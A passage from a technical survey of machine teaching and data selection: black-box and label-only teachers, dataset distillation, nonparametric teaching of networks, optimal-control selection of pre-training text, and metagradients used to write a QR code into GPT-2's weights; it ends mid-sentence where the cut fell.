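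The teacher uses two probability distributions over the pool, one for the beginning of training and one for the end, and shifts gradually from the first to the second. This leaves about 2,000 numbers to optimize for the larger pool. The program nudges these numbers in random directions, retrains the network after each nudge, and then moves them in whatever direction reduces the final error. For the larger pool, it tries 100 directions per update, and each requires at least one full training run. Finally, the teacher draws sequences from the optimized distributions and keeps the best one.

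The resulting sequences taught the network to pronounce untaught words better than sequences drawn uniformly or by word frequency. The shifting distributions also beat a single fixed distribution that had been optimized, so the timing of each word made some difference. But the two distributions were rather similar, which suggests that most of the gain came from choosing how often to show each word. Sen and colleagues also measured the results on the same untaught words that the teacher had optimized against, so the gains would probably be smaller on new words.

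The teacher tries to minimize the error after a fixed 10,000 examples, rather than the number of examples needed to reach a given model. A binary search over the length, as in NLP, could use this approach to look for the shortest sequence, but each round would need a new optimization, and failing to reach the model at some length would again not prove that no sequence of that length can reach it.

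Other recent methods simplify the choice. The maximum-principle method in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* gives each example one weight for the whole of training, so it selects examples but does not order them. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* orders examples only by difficulty. With a constant step size and a strong penalty on the model's weights, its best schedule puts hard examples first. When it optimizes the step size along with the difficulty, easy examples come first in every setting it considers. In a case without the penalty, the best step size then drops sharply just as the hard examples begin.

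## What if the teacher cannot see the learner or cannot write the examples freely?

The greedy teacher reads the learner's weights before every step, which an outsider usually cannot do. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends fake clicks to a recommendation system and can see only its responses.

### Predictions instead of weights

In their 2017 paper they describe two teachers for a learner that hides its weights but returns its prediction, w·x, on any example. The *surrogate teacher* keeps the greedy score, η²‖g‖² − 2η g·(w − w*), and computes the difficulty ‖g‖² from the prediction. The usefulness, g·(w − w*), contains the unknown w, so this teacher puts in its place

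(the learner's loss on the example) − (the target model's loss on the example).

For a convex loss, the usefulness is never smaller than this difference.

How well the substitute works depends on the loss. With squared loss and honest labels, the difference in loss is exactly half the usefulness. The surrogate teacher then picks the same example as the greedy teacher if all features have length 1 and η is below 1. With hinge loss, the difference in loss can be a poor estimate of usefulness. For example, if the learner gets two examples wrong by a margin of 0.5, and the target model gets one right by 1.2 and the other by 5, their usefulness is 1.7 and 5.5. The difference in loss is 1.5 for both, because hinge loss is zero for any margin of 1 or more. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogate teacher did poorly on support vector machines and suspected that a loose bound was the cause. It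 did worse than random examples on points spread evenly around a circle, with a teacher that used different features from the learner.

The teacher doesn't need the bound when the learner is linear. The gradient is then βx, so the usefulness is β(w·x − w*·x), which the teacher can calculate exactly from the same two predictions. The main difficulty is the number of questions, since scoring a pool of 2,000 examples takes 2,000 answers at every step.

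The *imitation teacher* asks for only one answer per step to keep its own copy of the learner, v, up to date. After each example it updates the copy by

v ← v − η_v(v·x − w·x)x,

which is a gradient step with the learner's prediction as the label. It then uses v in place of w to judge how useful each example is. Each answer corrects the copy only along x, so the copy can stay wrong in directions that the teacher hasn't shown, and no proof covers this method. In the experiments it did well. On MNIST it was almost as fast as the greedy teacher with full knowledge, although it used different features from the learner. On CIFAR-10, its target came from the final layer of a 9-layer or 12-layer network, while the learner was the final layer of a 6-layer one. It reduced the training loss slightly more slowly than the fully informed teacher and much faster than random examples did.

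### Setting the learner an exam

In their paper on black-box teaching, Liu and colleagues let the teacher stop and ask a batch of questions, which they call an exam. Teacher and learner may again use different features. Where the teacher has x, the learner has Gx, and G is an invertible matrix that the teacher doesn't know. The learner's prediction is

w·(Gx) = (Gᵀw)·x,

so in the teacher's features the learner behaves like a model with weights v = Gᵀw. This model is the *virtual learner*. It has d unknown weights, and each answer gives one linear equation in them, so d questions with linearly independent features determine v exactly. If the learner answers 0.3 to (1, 0) and 1.0 to (1, 1), for instance, v is (0.3, 0.7). The *active teacher* then applies the greedy rule to v.

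The same number of questions is enough if the learner returns a probability, because the teacher can convert that probability back into w·x. If the learner returns w·x when it is positive and zero otherwise, the teacher may have to repeat a question with the signs of the features reversed, so an exam takes up to 2d questions.

Whether one exam is enough depends on G. An example x changes v by −ηβGᵀGx, while the teacher would expect −ηβx. These agree for every x only if GᵀG is the identity matrix, so that G only rotates or reflects the features. In that case the teacher can hold one exam at the start and then update the virtual learner without further exams. For any other G, the active teacher holds an exam before every step.

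Liu and colleagues also state that, when one exam is enough, an error in it never grows. Their proof uses the same β for the real and the virtual learner, although the two make different predictions. The claim still holds for squared loss if ηR_x² is at most 2, because two such learners given the same example never move further apart. It can fail for hinge loss, because one learner may be just past the margin and not move while the other takes a full step.

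In one result, the paper counts only distinct exam questions, about d in total because the teacher can reuse them. In another, it counts every answer. Suppose the learner has d = 100 weights, η is 0.01, and the teacher wants to reduce the distance to the target by a factor of 1,000. A teacher with full knowledge needs 688 examples. With a single exam, examples and answers add up to 788. With an exam before every step, they add up to about 69,500, assuming that teaching still takes 688 steps. Random examples with honest labels achieve the same reduction in 69,400 steps. Answers don't change the learner and may take little effort to collect, but if each one takes as much effort as an example, a teacher who gives an exam before every step has no advantage over random examples.

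A teacher could avoid most of these exams by measuring GᵀG. Exams before and after a step show how v moved, which gives ηGᵀGx for that x. After d linearly independent examples, the teacher knows the whole matrix and needs no more exams. This takes d + 1 exams, or 10,100 answers for a learner with 100 weights.

### When the learner returns only a class

A classifier may reveal only the sign of w·x, which stays the same when all the weights are doubled. The answers therefore can't show the length of v, so Liu and colleagues assume that the teacher is told it. The teacher then finds the direction of v by active learning, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. An exam accurate to within ε takes about d² log(1/ε) questions, ignoring smaller factors. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so any method needs at least roughly d log₂(1/ε) questions. For 100 weights and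 an ε of 0.001, that minimum is about 1,000 questions, and the proven count is about 100 times as many.

| What the learner returns | Questions per exam | Teacher makes or combines examples | Teacher rescales pool items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prediction or a probability | d | Exponentially teachable | Exponentially teachable |
| Its prediction if positive, otherwise zero | Up to 2d | Exponentially teachable | Exponentially teachable |
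| Only the sign (length of v known) | About d² log(1/ε) | Exponentially teachable | Open |

The open case is difficult because multiplying a question by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the answer, and multiplying it by a negative number only reverses the sign. So a pool of 30 items allows only 30 different questions, and many models would produce the same 30 answers. A teacher might still learn more by watching when an answer flips during training.

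In experiments with 50 features and exact answers, the learner did not change for roughly as many steps as it had features, while the teacher held its exam. It then converged much faster than with random examples. Liu and colleagues also taught a classifier that returned only signs to tell 7 from 9 on MNIST. Teacher and learner used two different random projections of the images to 24 features, so no matrix G linked their features exactly, a harder case than the theory covers. The active teacher did about as well as a fully informed one early on but fell behind later, as errors in its estimates began to matter. The plots for learners that return signs show the number of training examples but leave out the exams.

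Yang and Baba (2020), in *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers*, study the case where the target model and the true labels are also unknown. They give an exam to a group of ten simulated students, assume that the students' models scatter around the true one, and estimate all the models together from the answers. Exams every 100 steps worked almost as well as exams at every step. The method helped weak students most, if the group also included some strong ones. On a wine-quality dataset, it made the strongest students worse in one setting, which Yang and Baba attribute to wrongly estimated labels.

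### Teaching through labels alone

A teacher may also control the labels but not the features, as in the work on label synthesis by Liu and colleagues. For squared loss and a randomly drawn x, putting their greedy label into the learner's update gives

w(t+1) = w(t) − [(w(t) − w*)·x / ‖x‖²] x.

The step size cancels out, leaving the Kaczmarz step. With the right labels, a slow learner therefore behaves as if its step size were 1/‖x‖². In the earlier comparison with 100 weights and η = 0.01, these labels would cut the number of random examples from 69,400 to about 1,375.

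Liu and colleagues also prove a more general guarantee. They treat a label as a factor that scales the gradient the true label would give, and set this factor in proportion to the learner's distance from w*. If one model fits every example and the loss meets certain conditions, the expected squared distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. But the rate depends on how steeply the loss on each single example rises away from w* in the direction where it rises least. For a linear model with two or more weights, that steepness is zero because the loss on one example doesn't change when w moves at right angles to x, so the theorem guarantees no progress. For squared loss, Strohmer and Vershynin's result on the Kaczmarz method provides the missing guarantee.

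Another theorem in the paper has the same weakness but doesn't use the target w*. The teacher only has to choose labels that make each step reduce the loss on its example by enough. Liu and colleagues therefore ask what the target is for, and answer that a rule based on w* is easier to set and that a label with several components gives the teacher more control than a single number.

In the linear regression experiments, looser limits on the labels generally gave faster convergence. When the label teacher could move a label by up to 2, it beat a greedy teacher who chose examples from the pool but kept their original labels. Choosing both the examples and their labels was faster than choosing only one. For a logistic learner telling 3 from 5 on MNIST, setting labels without limits worked about as well as choosing examples. When the teacher had to label each image 3 or 5, most of the labels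 it changed belonged to digits that people would also find ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to choose labels by looking 20 or 100 steps ahead. Looking 100 steps ahead worked only slightly better than looking 20 ahead. Choosing examples greedily still took the fewest steps, but the teachers that chose labels used less computing time.

### One fixed set for many starting points

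A teacher who can't question the learner and doesn't know its starting model has to write a single set of examples that works from many starts. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea in *Dataset Distillation* as a way to compress a large training set into a few synthetic examples. They choose M examples and a step size to minimize the average loss on the real data, over random starting models, after the learner takes one gradient step on all M examples together. They aim for a low loss rather than a particular model w*.

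For linear regression, they prove a lower bound on M. Stack the synthetic features as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a list y. One step on the whole set gives

w1 = (I − (η/M)XᵀX)w0 + (η/M)Xᵀy.

If w1 must be the best model from every starting point w0, then w0 must drop out of this equation, so (η/M)XᵀX must equal the identity matrix I. That is possible only if X has at least as many rows as there are weights, so M must be at least d. A teacher who knows w0 needs only one example if features or labels can be large enough.

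More steps on the same set would not help, because each step changes the model only within the span of the features. With fewer than d different examples, some part of w0 never changes.

The number of steps also grows when features have limited length. Suppose there are 100 weights, η = 0.01, features have length at most 1, and the possible starting models form a ball around the target. With a fixed list of examples, each step reduces the ball's volume by at most 1%, because it squeezes the ball only along the example's feature vector x. Labels don't affect the volume, since they shift all the models equally. Shrinking the ball by a factor of 1,000 in all 100 directions reduces its volume by a factor of 1,000^100, which takes at least 68,700 steps. Random examples with honest labels need about 69,400, so a fixed list can hardly beat random data here. An exam of 100 questions at the start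 would reduce the total to 788.

Neural networks are also harder to teach when the teacher doesn't know their starting weights. Wang and colleagues compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST into 10 synthetic ones that trained a network with known starting weights to 94% accuracy, compared with 99% for the full data. When the starting weights were random and unknown, 100 synthetic images trained the network to only 80%. Images made for one known set of starting weights often look like noise, while those made for many sets often show recognizable features of each class.

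For linear models, *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2025) shows that d + 1 examples can replace any larger distilled set without changing any model's squared loss, because that loss depends on the data only through averages of products of features and labels. Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for kernel ridge regression in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*. They approximate it by a linear model on fixed nonlinear features, and show that a distilled set whose size is proportional to the number of those features can reproduce the solution from the original data.

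A neural network learns its own features, so the training set may need to contain less than the number of weights suggests. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of L units, where the labels depend on only r directions in the d-dimensional input space. The algorithm starts with random synthetic examples and adjusts them so that their gradients match those of the real data. After one adjustment, each example lies almost entirely in the space of the r relevant directions. The distilled set thus encodes which directions matter, and this information is useful whatever the learner's initial weights.

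About r² such points are enough to train the hidden layer. Storing them with the output layer takes about r²d + L numbers, compared with about Ld for the whole network. With d = 1,000, r = 3 and L = 10,000, that is roughly 19,000 numbers instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. If r is 1, a single point can be enough. However, constructing the set takes many real examples, since the number required in the proof grows as d⁴.

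The proof also retrains the network from one fixed starting point, so it doesn't show that the distilled set works from others. Kinoshita and colleagues tested random starting points in an experiment with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and a target function that depended on one direction in the input. They pre-trained new networks on a single distilled point, then fitted the output layer to a different function of the same direction. The networks learned that function from relatively few examples.

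### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

A teacher who checks the learner can tolerate fairly large errors when estimating the learner's model. Liu and colleagues prove that the learner still converges exponentially fast if the error in the estimate is at most a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target. For squared loss with honest labels, if the estimate is off by half that distance, the example points at most 30 degrees away from the true error, so c² is at least 0.75. The 688 examples from before become at most about 920. But exams must get more accurate as the learner approaches the target. If their error falls only as 1/t² after t steps, the proven number of teaching examples rises to the order of 1/ε², the usual rate for random data with noisy labels.

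A teacher who chooses features and gives honest labels doesn't need to know the step size η as long as ηR_x² is at most 1, because the best example is then always the longest one in the direction of the error. A teacher who controls only the labels does need to know η. If the real step size is k times the assumed one, each example removes k times the error along x instead of exactly all of it. At k = 0.5 or 1.5, teaching takes about a third more examples. Above k = 2, each example that moves the learner pushes it further from the target.

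The teacher can measure the step size by giving the learner an exam, showing it one example and then giving it a second exam. Liu and colleagues count 2m + 1 extra samples for this, where m is the number of questions in each exam. For a learner with 100 weights that gives exact answers, the total is 201. If the teacher and learner use the same features, a single question can replace the second exam. The example moves the learner's weights only along its input x, so the learner's new prediction on x shows how far they moved.

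Liu and colleagues also tested a learner that departs from the assumed update rule by "forgetting": it adds a random vector to its weights after each step. They compared the active teacher with a "lazy" one, which knows the starting model and simulates a learner that doesn't forget, but never checks the real one. When the task was to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST and the learner answered exams only with signs, forgetting greatly slowed the lazy teacher's learner, while the active teacher's learner still converged quickly. They conclude that exams make a forgetful learner exponentially teachable. If the random vectors have a fixed typical size, this can hold only until the learner's distance from the target model is about that size, because the learner adds another random vector after the teacher's last example.

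The experiments did not include learners with momentum, which carry over part of each step into the next. Such a learner has a second hidden vector, its current velocity, which one exam of its predictions can't reveal. The teacher would have to compare two exams in a row.

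## Do these methods shorten the training of neural networks?

In experiments from 2024 to 2026, these methods saved between about 12% and 50% of the training time or computation. Some researchers extended the greedy teacher from weights to functions, which they call *nonparametric teaching*. Others used the maximum principle to choose text for training language models.

### Teaching a function instead of weights

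The greedy teacher measures progress by the distance between w and w*. This is a poor measure for a neural network, because very different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the learner's whole function f as the model. The learner's prediction on an input x is f(x), the target function is f*, and the honest label is f*(x).

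The learner still takes one gradient step per example. Under squared loss, the example (x, y) changes the prediction on every input x′ from f(x′) to

f(x′) − η(f(x) − y)K(x, x′).

The *kernel* K(x, x′) is a fixed measure of similarity between x and x′ that determines how much a correction at x changes the prediction at x′. Suppose the prediction at x is 2 too high, η is 0.1, K(x, x) is 1 and K(x, x′) is 0.5. The update then lowers the prediction at x by 0.2 and the prediction at x′ by 0.1. This update rule is called *functional gradient descent*. The linear learner is the special case in which K(x, x′) = x·x′.

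The greedy choice follows in the same way as for linear learners. Write e = f − f* for the remaining error. Every kernel comes with its own way of measuring the size of a function, and in that measure an honest example reduces the squared distance to the target by

ηe(x)²(2 − ηK(x, x)).

If K(x, x) is the same for all inputs and ηK(x, x) is below 2, the best example is the one with the largest gap between output and target, |f(x) − f*(x)|. For small η, this is nearly true even if K(x, x) varies, because the reduction is then close to 2η(f(x) − f*(x))².

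Zhang and colleagues derive almost the same rule by looking for the example with the largest gradient, whose length under squared loss is |e(x)|√K(x, x). Later methods for networks leave out the square-root factor to save computation. By the formula above, this should not make the teaching less effective when the steps are small. The teacher needs access to the learner's function but not to its step size or loss.

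The theorems for neural networks are weaker than those for linear learners. The bound for random examples with honest labels grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the bound for the greedy teacher is lower. Both are upper bounds, so the difference between them doesn't show how much faster greedy teaching is.

### The kernel of a neural network

A network takes its gradient steps in weights, and its function changes as a result. Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the prediction f(x) with respect to each weight. An example (x, y) changes the weights by −η(f(x) − y)∇f(x). To first order, the prediction on another input x′ then changes by

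−η(f(x) − y) ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

This is the functional update with ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) in place of K(x, x′). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this product in 2018 as the *neural tangent kernel*. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019) also treats network training as approximate functional gradient descent, smoothed by this kernel. *Nonparametric Teaching of Implicit Neural Representations* (2024) uses this connection to teach multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network.

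Because ∇f(x) depends on the weights, the kernel changes during training, except in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Two later papers try to solve this problem for networks of ordinary width: *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) and *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The second covers networks built on attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh the parts of their input against each other. Both state that, as training time goes to infinity, the network's kernel at each training example converges to the fixed kernel of functional gradient descent.

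The theorem assumes a loss that is convex in the predictions and steps small enough to treat training as continuous. In the version for attention, the proof also requires the derivative of the loss to go to zero on every training example, so it assumes that training succeeds. It also starts by assuming that the network follows functional gradient descent with a fixed kernel, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. Even if the theorem holds, it describes the end of training, when the teacher has little left to do.

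In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues tracked the kernel on ten training points while a vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, trained for 800 *epochs* (passes through the data). The kernel changed quickly in the first 50 epochs and very little after about 200, so a fixed kernel was a reasonable approximation for most of that run, at least on those ten points.

The same paper states that the loss falls at a guaranteed rate if the kernel never exceeds some constant γ and the step size is small enough. This can't be right as stated, because a kernel close to zero also stays below γ, and a network with such a kernel hardly learns. The proof uses an upper bound on the kernel where it needs a lower one. The proposition also concerns training on the full dataset and doesn't compare chosen examples with random ones. So neither result proves that selection shortens training,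 and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

### Graphs, language models and images

In these experiments, the teacher has access to the target function f* only through the labels in an existing dataset, so the examples with the largest gap between output and target are those on which the network currently performs worst. Choosing these examples closely resembles maximal correction in the Kaczmarz method.

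The 2025 method, GraNT, trains graph convolutional networks, which predict a property of a graph by passing information between connected nodes. Four of its datasets consist of molecules, and the other two are synthetic. The version in the table trains on the batches of graphs with the largest average gap. The baseline is the same network trained without selection.

| Dataset | Minutes without selection | Minutes with GraNT | Time saved | Test score, without and with |
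|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, 130,000 molecules | 161 | 107 | 34% | Error 0.0051, 0.0051 |
| ZINC, 250,000 molecules | 551 | 349 | 37% | Error 0.0048, 0.0048 |
| ogbg-molhiv, 41,000 molecules | 36 | 24 | 33% | ROC-AUC 0.757, 0.768 |
| ogbg-molpcba, 438,000 molecules | 2,170 | 1,341 | 38% | Average precision 0.327, 0.336 |
| Synthetic regression, 50,000 graphs | 56 | 38 | 31% | Error 0.0007, 0.0007 |
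| Synthetic classification, 50,000 graphs | 194 | 102 | 47% | ROC-AUC 0.915, 0.916 |

ROC-AUC and average precision both measure how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and higher is better. These savings correspond to speedups of 1.4 to 1.9 times, with no loss in the test scores. A finer version, which picks single graphs within each batch, saved only 26% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra time it takes to choose. They also compared GraNT with GDeR, another method that trains on part of the data, on ogbg-molhiv. With the same type of network, GraNT took 1,457 seconds and scored 0.768, while GDeR took 1,772 seconds and scored 0.726.

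AtteNT, the 2026 method, applies the rule to transformers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open language models from 2023 and 2024 with about seven billion parameters each (LLaMA 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) on mathematics, programming and conversation. The first of five training epochs used all the data, and the other four used only the 70% of examples with the highest loss. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on all the data.

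Average training time fell from 246 to 213 minutes for LLaMA, from 204 to 180 for Mistral and from 228 to 201 for Gemma. The abstract gives the average saving as 13.01%, but these times give about 12.4%. Scores rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by 0.5 to 3.5 points on tests scored out of 100. The exception was LLaMA's conversation score, which fell from 4.58 to 4.49.

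The saving was larger for images. A vision transformer trained from scratch for 800 epochs on 50 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AtteNT increased the share of data it used from 20% to 80% during training. It drew examples at random, favouring those with a higher loss, instead of always taking those with the highest loss. Training took 980 minutes instead of 1,234, a saving of 20.58%. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 92.3% against 92.2%, and a score for estimating depth in images rose from 52.1 to 57.2.

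A control experiment shows that the time saved comes from training on fewer examples, and that selecting them by loss keeps accuracy from falling. Under one schedule for the share of data, training took 995 minutes with selection by loss and 966 with random selection. With random selection, however, classification accuracy dropped from 92.1% to 88.6%, and a score for dividing images into labelled regions dropped from 52.2 to 45.3.

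### Choosing pre-training text with the maximum principle

The greedy rule ranks examples by their immediate benefit to the learner. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, instead ranks them by their effect over many training steps. The method is designed for *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

Every text n in the corpus gets a weight γₙ. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. If gₙ(t) is the gradient of the loss on text n at the model w(t), the learner takes the steps

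w(t+1) = w(t) − η(γ₁g₁(t) + γ₂g₂(t) + …).

Let J(w) be the *downstream loss*, the model's loss on a small set of examples that represent what it should be good at. The aim is to choose the weights that minimize

J(w(1)) + J(w(2)) + … + J(w(T)).

This sum is small if the downstream loss falls early and stays low. Minimizing it differs from the minimum-time problem because there is no w* to reach, the number of steps T is fixed beforehand, and each step adds J(w) to the total instead of 1. Each text also keeps the same weight throughout training, so the teacher can't respond to what the learner does.

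The co-state p(t) again measures how a small change in the model would affect the remaining cost. It runs backwards from the last step, where p(T) = ∇J(w(T)), by the rule

p(t) = ∇J(w(t)) + p(t+1) − ηH(t)p(t+1).

H(t) is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss at w(t). The first term is the effect of the change on the downstream loss at step t. The other two give its effect on all later steps, allowing for the fact that the next gradient step passes on only part of the change, or enlarges it. Each text then gets the score

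Sₙ = p(1)·gₙ(0) + p(2)·gₙ(1) + … + p(T)·gₙ(T−1).

Adding a small amount δ to the weight γₙ lowers the summed downstream loss by about ηδSₙ. Because the weights are fixed across steps, only the total Sₙ matters. If the teacher could change the weights at every step, it would use each term of the sum to choose the weight for that step.

A one-weight learner shows the calculation. The weight starts at 0, η is 0.5, and T is 2. Two examples both have the feature 1, one with the label 1 and the other with the label 0, and each has a weight of ½ in the training loss. The downstream loss is ½(w − 1)². The learner moves to 0.25 and then to 0.375. Working backwards,

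p(2) = 0.375 − 1 = −0.625

p(1) = (0.25 − 1) − 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.625 = −1.0625.

The example labelled 1 scores 1.53 and the other scores −0.16. Raising the first example's γ by 0.01 lowers the summed loss by about 0.0077.

The maximum principle requires the best weights to maximize the sum of all the γₙSₙ. Used directly as an update, this would put the entire weight on the single text with the highest score. Gu and colleagues instead increase each weight in proportion to its score and then rescale. A full solution would repeat this many times, and each repetition would involve training the large model from start to finish. They use a much cheaper procedure:

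1. Train a small proxy model with 160 million parameters on the unselected text, and save it after 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 steps.
2. From each saved model, train for 100 steps on a random sample of 160,000 texts, run the co-state backwards, and compute the scores once. Average the results over the five saved models.
3. Fine-tune another small language model, with 125 million parameters, to predict these scores from the text alone.
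4. Use it to score the whole corpus of 125 billion tokens (word pieces), and keep the best 40%, with some randomness for the sake of variety.

The downstream loss was computed on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses, and the models were tested on other tasks. All models trained on 50 billion tokens. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0% accuracy on nine benchmarks when trained on the selected text and 49.3% when trained on randomly drawn text. The best of three rival selection methods reached 49.6%. With the selected text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training using half the computation.

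That twofold speedup doesn't include the computation needed to select the text, which was about a ninth of that used for the full training run. Counting it would reduce the speedup to about 1.6 times for a single model trained only until it matches the baseline. But the selected text can be used to train any number of models, which spreads the selection computation across them.

The saving in data is an estimate. When only 50 billion tokens were available, the best approach was to keep a quarter of them and train on that quarter four times. Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of ordinary training, which they calculated would need another 42 billion tokens to do as well, or 1.8 times as much data in total. They also extrapolated to a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and predicted that selecting data would lower its loss from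 2.851 to 2.838.

### Why are the gains only constant factors?

The theory guarantees a smaller gain than the phrase "exponential speedup" suggests. For linear learners, a teacher is faster than random sampling by only a constant factor when both use true labels, and that factor can be small if the teacher must choose examples from a pool. In the network experiments, the chosen and unchosen data come from the same dataset, with the same labels. This could partly explain why the speedup is only 1.5, but it is an inference from linear models that none of these experiments tests on networks.

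The design of the fine-tuning experiment also limited the speedup it could show. With AtteNT, the model trained for one epoch on all the examples and four epochs on 70% of them, the equivalent of 3.8 full epochs instead of 5. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the speedup could not exceed a factor of 1.32, however well the examples were chosen. The measured speedup was 1.14. The time spent choosing examples may account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't break the time down.

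Zhang and colleagues tested how much the scoring matters for the vision transformer. When AtteNT recalculated the losses at fixed intervals, training took between 1,285 and 1,319 minutes, longer than training without selection. When the intervals grew longer over time, it took between 963 and 995 minutes. Frequent checks help the teacher choose better examples, and most of the scores in this test were higher with them, but the checks can use up all the time that selection saves. The theory's definition of teaching time does not include the time spent on these checks.

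The vision transformer's classification accuracy was 92.2% when it trained on all the data and 91.4% when it trained on a fixed share of 80%. Accuracy fell to 85.6% with a share of 70% and to 58.2% with 40%. This drop limits the speedup from simply leaving examples out, although the share that rose from 20% to 80% did better than any of the fixed shares below 100%.

Always choosing the examples with the highest loss, the strictest form of the greedy rule, worked less well than choosing at random with a preference for high losses. The strict rule reached 91.4% accuracy in classification and a score of 48.4 in image segmentation, compared with 92.3% and 52.6 for the random one. The cause could be a lack of variety in the chosen examples, or wrong labels, since a mislabelled example keeps a high loss as long as the network predicts the correct label. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations,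 and Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of noisy labels to future work.

There is a further reason to doubt the rule for language, though nobody has isolated it as a cause. The target function would give the probability of every possible next word, but a text contains only the word its author wrote. An unpredictable word produces a high loss even in a perfect model, so a high loss is a poor sign of a large gap between output and target. Subtracting the loss that a better model would still have should help, and the surrogate teacher did this for linear learners. Yet RHO-Loss, a selection method of this kind and one of the three rivals in the pre-training experiments, did no better than random text. Both scored 47.0% with the smaller of two models, and with the larger, RHO-Loss scored 48.9% against 49.3% for random text.

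Gu and colleagues tested several of their own approximations. Without selection, average accuracy in this set of runs was 43.2%. The full method, which looked 100 steps ahead, reached 45.0%, and a version that looked only one step ahead reached 44.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on looking further ahead. The stage of training mattered more, since accuracy was only 43.4% with saved models from steps 50,000 to 100,000 instead of the first 50,000.

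A larger proxy model produced better selections, so using a small one reduces their quality. The small proxy's scores are also hard to predict from the text, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 between predicted and actual scores. Using a single round of updates appears to do less harm. In a simulation small enough to solve the whole problem, the simplified procedure kept most of the benefit of the exact one. Whether that holds for a real language model is unknown.

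Gu and colleagues didn't compare fixed weights with weights that change during training, so we can only guess how much worse fixed weights do. The results on saved models hint that the difference could be large. The texts that are useful early in training may not be the ones that are useful later, and a fixed selection has to average over both.

The shape of a language model's loss curve also makes it likely that the speedup is a constant factor. After an initial phase, the part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law, C/t^c after t steps. Gu and colleagues show that minimizing the summed loss tends to lower C and raise c. If selection changes only C, the speedup is the same at every loss. With c = 0.3, for example, cutting C by 20% makes training about 2.1 times as fast. A higher c would make the speedup grow as the target loss falls, but the number of steps needed to reduce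 the removable loss to ε would still be a power of 1/ε. For that number to grow only logarithmically, as it does with linear teachers, the loss would have to stop following a power law, and the measured curves show no sign of that.

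## How precisely can training data alone set a large model's weights?

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases of Wikipedia articles to write a scannable QR code into the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The code covers 441 of the model's roughly 125 million weights. To find the right text, they used *metagradients*, which are derivatives taken through a whole training run.

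### Differentiating through a training run

A metagradient is the derivative of a quantity measured after training with respect to something chosen beforehand, such as the weight of each example, a pixel in a training image or the step size. Let J(w(T)) be the quantity measured at the end, and let example n again have the weight γₙ in the training loss. The co-state starts from p(T) = ∇J(w(T)) and runs backwards by

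p(t) = p(t+1) − ηH(t)p(t+1).

This is the rule used earlier to select pre-training text, without the term for the loss at each intermediate step, because only the final model matters here. The metagradient for γₙ is −ηSₙ, where Sₙ is the same score as before, computed with this co-state. For the one-weight learner from the last section, raising the first example's γ by 0.01 lowers the final downstream loss by about 0.0039, and the downstream loss summed over both steps by about 0.0077.

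Repeating this calculation solves a discretized control problem by gradient descent. The teacher picks the inputs, runs the learner forward to get the states, runs the co-state backward, and adjusts the inputs. Lessard and colleagues' solver instead treats every intermediate model as an unknown, which for 96 steps of GPT-2 would add 12 billion unknowns. Gradient descent avoids these unknowns, but it can stop at a poor solution and doesn't search for a smaller T.

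The backward pass needs the learner's states in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory. With the Adam optimizer, a state includes two running averages for every weight, so 96 states of GPT-2 would fill about 144 gigabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one, which works if all randomness is fixed. If REPLAY divides a run of T steps into k segments, then each segment into k smaller ones and so on, it stores on the order of k·log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. For 1,024 steps, k = 2 means about 20 states and 11 runs, while k = 32 means about 64 states and 3 runs.

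Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that one metagradient for a small image classifier takes, in practice, three to five times as much computation as ordinary training. They also tested how well metagradients predict the effect of removing training examples. When they removed a random 1% and retrained, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters. Removing more data, up to 20%, made the predictions less accurate, because a derivative describes only small changes.

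One replay gives the effect of every example on a single number. A teacher with a full target model w* needs only one such number, J = ½‖w(T) − w*‖². Learning how each example affects each of 441 weights separately would take 441 replays. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this kind of computation by measuring a few well-chosen combinations of the quantities and estimating the rest.

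Metagradients of standard training are often infinite or useless for optimization, because tiny changes to the data can change the outcome erratically. Engstrom and colleagues fix this by modifying the learner, for example by making the network wider or scaling down its final outputs, usually at a small cost in accuracy. With such learners they got good results on several tasks:

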